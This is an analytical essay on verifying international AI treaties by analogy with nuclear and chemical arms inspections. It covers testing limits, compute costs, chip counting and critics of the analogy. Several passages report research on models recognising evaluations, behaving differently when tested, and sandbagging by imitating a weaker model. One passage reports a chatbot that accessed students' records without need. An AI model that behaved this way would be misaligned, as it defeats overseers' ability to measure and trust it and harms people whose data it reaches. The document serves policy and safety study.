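If a model completes a dangerous task, the evaluator knows it has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. According to Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the main obstacle to an "IAEA for AI" is that tests cannot prove that an ability is absent.

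Rare behaviour makes the problem worse. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To have only a 5% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs at rate p, an evaluator needs about 3 ÷ p tests. Behaviour that occurs once in a thousand conversations requires 3,000 tests, and behaviour that occurs once in a million requires 3 million. If the model had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a million would mean 100 dangerous answers daily. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) concludes that for sufficiently rare harms, no test on anything like current budgets could certify that a model is safe. In such cases, it recommends asking for other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger tests.

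Like an AI verifier, the IAEA cannot prove absence, since a clean wipe sample does not prove that a room never held uranium. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but are not evidence that a model has a dangerous hidden ability.

A treaty could avoid part of the problem by defining compliance as staying below a set score in an agreed test, with fixed tasks, tools and time limits. The verifier would certify only that result. The IAEA's 8-kilogram planning figure for plutonium is a similar convention, but it rests on well-understood physics, while the link between a test score and real harm is much looser. Governments might treat a pass as proof of safety when a determined user could still find a prompt that the test missed.

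### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a uranium particle, an AI model might behave differently because someone is measuring it. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness."

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. The models read records of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses and judged whether each came from a test. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The score is roughly the chance that a model, given one test and one real use at random, rates the test as more test-like, so guessing would score 0.5. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best. A 2025 study of nine models found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 for tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

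Li and colleagues asked the models directly about being tested, and for each model they picked the questions that worked best. These scores therefore don't show how often a model thinks about being tested when nobody asks. They also found that the results depended partly on which model had produced the records of real use, so small differences between models may mean little.

Other evidence suggests that models' ability to detect tests matters in practice. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Anthropic that its Sonnet 4.5 model mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Several research groups have strengthened or weakened the internal signals linked to this ability, which changed models' safety-relevant behavior. These experiments are stronger evidence than a remark in a transcript, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it, or mention it without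 changing its behavior.

If a model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, further tests of the same kind provide almost no new evidence. The formula for rare behaviour no longer applies, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical account of this limit, in which a test can establish a minimum for a model's ability but never a maximum. The theory represents each evaluator and each model by the things it can tell apart. If a model can make every distinction the evaluator makes, and can identify which distinctions those are, it can answer as a weaker model would, just as a fluent French speaker can pose as a beginner. A model that lacks one of the distinctions can't fake it, and will fail once the evaluator asks about it.

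Mahran proves that no evaluator who sees only a model's behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. Real models may imitate less perfectly, and the theory covers the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient for success. An evaluator with access to the model's weights has more options. Mahran cites published findings that adding random noise to the weights can expose deliberate underperformance, because the noise can restore answers the model had suppressed.

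Iran altered the Kalaye workshop before letting nuclear inspectors take samples, and Syria cleared the ruins of its reactor. But once inspectors had collected a sample, neither government could change what it contained. An AI developer can also prepare for an inspection, and the model may then behave differently because it is being tested. Giving the model a coded name or sending it to a second laboratory would not help if it recognised the questions. Evaluators could make their tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, though they would need to keep doing so as models improve.

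Researchers disagree about whether a verifier needs frontier AI to judge frontier AI. Rost argues that an inspector must be as capable as a system to check its abilities, which isn't true of physical checks. Mahran's theory similarly implies that only a more discerning evaluator can establish more. But Mahran also shows that several evaluators with different strengths can together notice more than any one of them. Tests with planted properties could measure how much a less capable team misses.

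### How quickly the methods age

The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work because the weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their procedures continually.

Prices give some idea of how fast AI is changing. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a graduate-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

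The rate of decline was 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. It also slows with time, from about 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and only a 3.2-fold fall on another. The rate for dangerous tasks might differ from all of these.

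Even so, a verifier could not rely for long on high costs to prevent misuse. If the cost of computing for an AI-assisted attack started at $100,000 and fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two. A laboratory usually takes at least two years to qualify for the IAEA's network.

Epoch AI's figure concerns the cost of running models, so it does not show how quickly a limit on training would become outdated. But training can also become more efficient. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a rule stops working because too many people could break it. Suppose the computation needed to train a model with a particular dangerous ability falls by two-thirds each year. Training that takes 10²⁶ calculations now would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years. Completing it in two years would require about 1,600 H100s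 now but only about 20 by then. A verifier that lowered its limit to keep up would have to watch far more sites.

The treaty could require models to be submitted for testing and let technical staff update the tests without an amendment, just as the OPCW's organisers choose new chemicals for each graded test without amending the Convention. The IAEA's powers also grew gradually, from safeguards on research reactors and small power reactors to much more intrusive inspections. An AI body may not have as much time. Ansari cites a warning that comparable institutions for AI could also take "years or decades" to build.

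Falling prices help the verifier a little, since rerunning last year's tests on cheaper models costs less, but they don't make the newest model cheap to test. Chip counts should stay valid longer than the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, because a new prompt or tool can change what a model can do but not how many chips are in a building.

### Expertise inside the companies

The IAEA could borrow specialists for Iraq from governments, which had led the development of nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, so an AI verifier would often have to borrow specialists from the company it was inspecting or from one of its competitors.

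Hiring senior engineers away from frontier AI companies would be expensive. Pay figures in an article by Andersson Sundén and colleagues imply that these engineers earn roughly 4 to 38 times as much as IAEA and OPCW inspectors. The article gives no source for the figures, and it compares senior engineers with inspectors in general. International officials also usually pay no national income tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap in take-home pay. The exact ratio is uncertain, but a large gap is plausible. The article's more important point is that arms control inspectors have few private employers to choose from, whereas AI companies would compete with the verifier for the same people.

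Higher salaries would not solve the problem of access. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) writes from experience as an AI auditor that outsiders generally depend on the goodwill of a system's builders to learn about its failures.

### Duties that carry over

Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, seal them and watch the exits. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Inspectors could watch for chips leaving a data centre in much the same way, without knowing how to train a model. Rost's objection does not apply to physical checks, because they do not require inspectors to be as capable as what they inspect.

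Chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, and smugglers have reportedly moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale. Counting chips therefore works much better for confirming a declaration than for finding an undeclared site. The IAEA has the same weakness, but it would be more serious for an AI verification body.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes the most detailed case that the problem is manageable. Baker examined nonproliferation treaties, American-Soviet and American-Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. In each area, the strongest verification system had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, most seriously in Iraq. Baker concludes that, with preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying large-scale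 training would be no worse than those governments had already overcome in the nuclear case.

Preparation would take substantial work. Engineers would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to set up a limited system early, with powers they could expand quickly. The record also leaves out failures that nobody detected. The argument is still fairly strong for training limits, partly because states have accepted very intrusive checks before. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

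The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker when inspectors have to judge danger. One of Baker's sample rules would require a developer to stop training a model once it reached a certain level on an objective test of cyberattacks. Inspections like the nuclear ones can help establish whether the developer stopped, but not whether the test measures the danger correctly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the difference as a shift from asking whether a substance is present to asking whether a capability is dangerous. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an accurate inventory of chips doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

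Checking records falls between counting chips and judging danger. A verifier can compare training logs, electricity bills and chip inventories, much as the IAEA compares a plant's accounts with its own measurements. But nuclear operators have to keep accounts, while AI developers may have no record of the events that matter most. August describes a university chatbot that opened students' personal records without needing to. Engineers fixed the fault, but nobody was responsible for recording such incidents, and August learned of it only because the university had volunteered for an audit. August proposes that governments require developers to register frontier models, report incidents by a legal deadline, and accept audits that also cover the places where they test models. These rules would give the verifier more records to check, but it would still need other evidence to discover what a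 developer had left out.

### Rejecting the analogy or borrowing from it

Some critics want to abandon the nuclear comparison altogether. Afina and Lewis's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that the technologies are too different. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* objects that it is less clear how AI could cause a catastrophe than how nuclear weapons could. This matters for verification because inspectors need to know what to look for. The uncertainty is less of an obstacle to a narrow rule, such as a limit on training, because governments can check compliance even if they disagree about the reason for the rule.

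In October 2026, responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru that verification was "practically impossible" in technical terms. He cited secrecy, the huge number of users, and how easily AI spreads into other systems (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). His objection applies strongly to a rule covering every user, but much less strongly to one covering a few hundred large data centres.

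AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison more fully, for three reasons. The first is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. The second is that no AI ingredient is as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. The article accepts that a few companies now dominate the production of advanced chips, but predicts that competitors will catch up. The third reason is that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

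The second argument is the strongest against a plan to keep AI from spreading. It is weaker against an agreement between countries that already have frontier AI, which would need to account for each other's chips but not monopolise them. The third argument may even help the verifier. For the IAEA, 8 kilograms of plutonium matters even in a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, where it is only 0.1% of the total. If danger rises gradually, a developer that exceeds a training limit by 0.1% gains very little, so a less precise verifier could still be useful. That reasoning would fail if a small improvement could give a model a sudden and decisive advantage, which AI Frontiers considers possible but unproven.

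The article recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration instead of an IAEA. These are sensible templates for making products safer, but they would do less to reassure rival governments that neither was secretly training a forbidden model. Arms control inspectors were created to provide that kind of reassurance.

Defenders of the comparison differ in how much they would borrow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical treaties the strongest precedents for binding AI rules with technical inspections. Krawec takes no position on whether an "IAEA for AI" should exist and examines the IAEA's tools one at a time. Under one of them, states voluntarily give the agency extra information, such as trade data. AI developers already publish reports on their models, and Krawec suggests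 they could add summaries of computing use, known cases of misuse, and results of safety tests. Krawec rates this as moderately feasible because it needs no new treaty but depends on companies' willingness.

Borrowing individual tools is the more convincing approach, because a flaw in the overall comparison does not make every tool useless. But the tools support one another. The IAEA checks a state's reports against its inspectors' findings and information from other sources. A company's voluntary report is worth much less if nobody has the authority to check it.
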